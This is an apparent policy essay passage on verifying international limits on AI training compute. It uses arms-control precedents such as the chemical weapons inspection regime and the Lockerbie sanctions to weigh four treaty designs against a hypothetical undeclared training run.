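The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, so this history does not prove that such inspections are useless. But a state that suspected a secret training run would have the same reasons to hesitate to request one. One remedy would be to make short-notice visits routine, for example by choosing some sites at random each month, so that a request would no longer be seen as an accusation.

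National law can also delay or block inspections. The 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in the United States lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. If a company objects to a challenge inspection, American officials also need a search warrant based on probable cause. An AI agreement with a 24-hour deadline would need judges to rule very quickly, and a government could not promise how they would rule.

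### Trade secrets and strategic secrets

Concern about trade secrets helped defeat a similar system for biology. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required declarations and allowed visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put confidential business information and national security at risk. The American drug industry had opposed intrusive visits, partly because of the Russian inspection of Pfizer described earlier.

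Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, attributes the failure to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biological defense and export controls. He adds that dual-use equipment made the politics harder.

The main trade association for American chemical companies helped work out the inspection rules for the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to ratify it. The companies had a commercial reason to support the convention, since it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that don't join. The MIRI draft would create a similar incentive by letting only member countries own or operate large numbers of AI chips. AI companies might accept inspectors if the alternative were losing their data centers.

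Companies would still have a lot to lose from AI inspections. To find out what a cluster trained, an inspector may need the code, data and model, which are the company's most valuable secrets. A chemical inspector, by contrast, can look for a nerve agent without learning how a company makes its best-selling pesticide.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes ways to inspect a data center while limiting what inspectors learn about what it computes. Seals and sensors can show whether anyone has tampered with the equipment without revealing anything about the computing. The data center could also give inspectors cryptographic commitments, which are digital fingerprints of its records. Inspectors could use these to detect later changes to the records without seeing the records themselves. In a dispute, the operator could use a facility that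 both sides trust to prove what it had computed.

No existing system does all of this. Harack and colleagues think existing hardware could come close, and that with a serious effort governments could verify compliance with rules on data center computing within a few years. These methods would mainly protect honest operators who had installed the equipment in advance. A hidden warehouse would have no seals or fingerprints, so inspectors would need to look at the machines.

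States have secrets of their own to protect. Chip inventories and network layouts can reveal how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power and which sites do military work. Daley argues that this can set off a loop in which a government restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions increase doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, especially if AI allows inspectors to infer more from the same data.

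In the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Daley proposes designing each check so that it answers the compliance question and reveals as little else as possible. The inspected state could confirm what the inspectors had collected and kept. He concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a determined state. But the approach suits agreements that do not require proof of direction. Inspectors who need to show only that an undeclared cluster exists can do without the customer lists, contracts and emails they would want if they had to show that a ministry ordered a run.

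### Judging a government by its response

An agreement could also set deadlines for a government to respond once it learns of a suspected violation. It might have one day to open the site, one more to stop the run, and a few months to bring charges. Missing these deadlines would put the government in breach even if it had known nothing beforehand, but the company's guilt alone would not. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach.

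The UN Security Council sanctioned Libya over the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, without first having to establish whether its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had ordered the attack. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence officers in 1991 and demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya did not comply, so the Council imposed sanctions the next year. The sanctions eventually worked, but Libya did not surrender the men until 1999.

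A compute cap would need to work much faster. Under the MIRI draft, an accused government must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then immediately called for an inspection, the site would have to open a day later. The total of six days is about a fifth of the time 1,000 H100s need to reach 10^24 FLOP, but 10,000 H100s could reach it in three days, before the explanation was due. The draft also sets no deadline for prosecution. Daley argues that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning, and he wants continuous checks during training as well as a rapid challenge process.

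A guilty government could exploit a timetable by taking the required steps for show. It could raid the company and convict a manager but keep a copy of the model. Iraq tried something like this when it blamed Hussein Kamel for hiding its weapons documents. The government's own police and regulators would carry out the response, and officials who wanted to keep their jobs might avoid asking who had approved the run.

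Regulators can also yield to local interests without any national plan to cheat. In the 2010s some Chinese local officials shielded polluting factories from national rules, and enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province might protect a successful AI company in the same way.

The best safeguard against a staged investigation is to require steps that a government cannot easily stage alone. Foreign inspectors could copy the logs before the police removed anything and interview staff without their managers present. The foreign auditors described earlier could also help, as could the asylum that the MIRI draft offers whistleblowers. These measures would make staging an investigation riskier, but they would not protect against a government that had told only one or two people at the company about its role.

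### One case under the four designs

Suppose a private company in State A is training a model on 1,000 undeclared H100s in a rented warehouse. On day 20 a technician tells State B about the run, and State B raises it with State A's government, which says it knew nothing. At the training speed assumed earlier, the run has used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and will pass the cap of 10^24 on day 29.

| Design | What State B must show | What State A's denial changes | Where this leaves State B |
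|---|---|---|---|
| State answers for all training on its territory | The run passed the cap in State A | At most the penalty | Sure of a breach, but only from day 29 |
| State must declare large clusters | The cluster exists and is not on the register | At most the penalty | Sure of a breach on day 20 if it can prove the cluster exists |
| Challenge inspection | Enough evidence to justify a visit | Nothing, if State A cannot block the visit | Able to confirm the cluster and perhaps the run |
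| State judged by its response | State A received the warning and missed a deadline | Nothing once the deadlines start | With a stopped run or a clear breach by about day 26 |

State B would do best to use the last three together. The technician's report could justify an inspection, the inspection could prove that the cluster exists, and the deadlines would force State A to act before the run passed the cap. The territorial rule would matter more if State B heard about the run only after the company had finished it and dispersed the chips.

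Under the MIRI draft's rules, State A could veto both the inspection and any finding against it if it were the United States or China. State B would then have only the technician's account and whatever its own intelligence services could add, and it would have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and doing nothing. Barring a suspected state from voting on its own case would solve this in principle, but both countries might refuse to sign an agreement with that rule.

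Even if State A cooperates fully, State B may never learn whether an official privately approved the run. The difference matters to State B because a deceived government needs help with supervision, while one that cheated will probably try again. State B also could not be sure that the episode was over, because inspectors could watch the company delete the partly trained model but could not prove that nobody had kept a copy.
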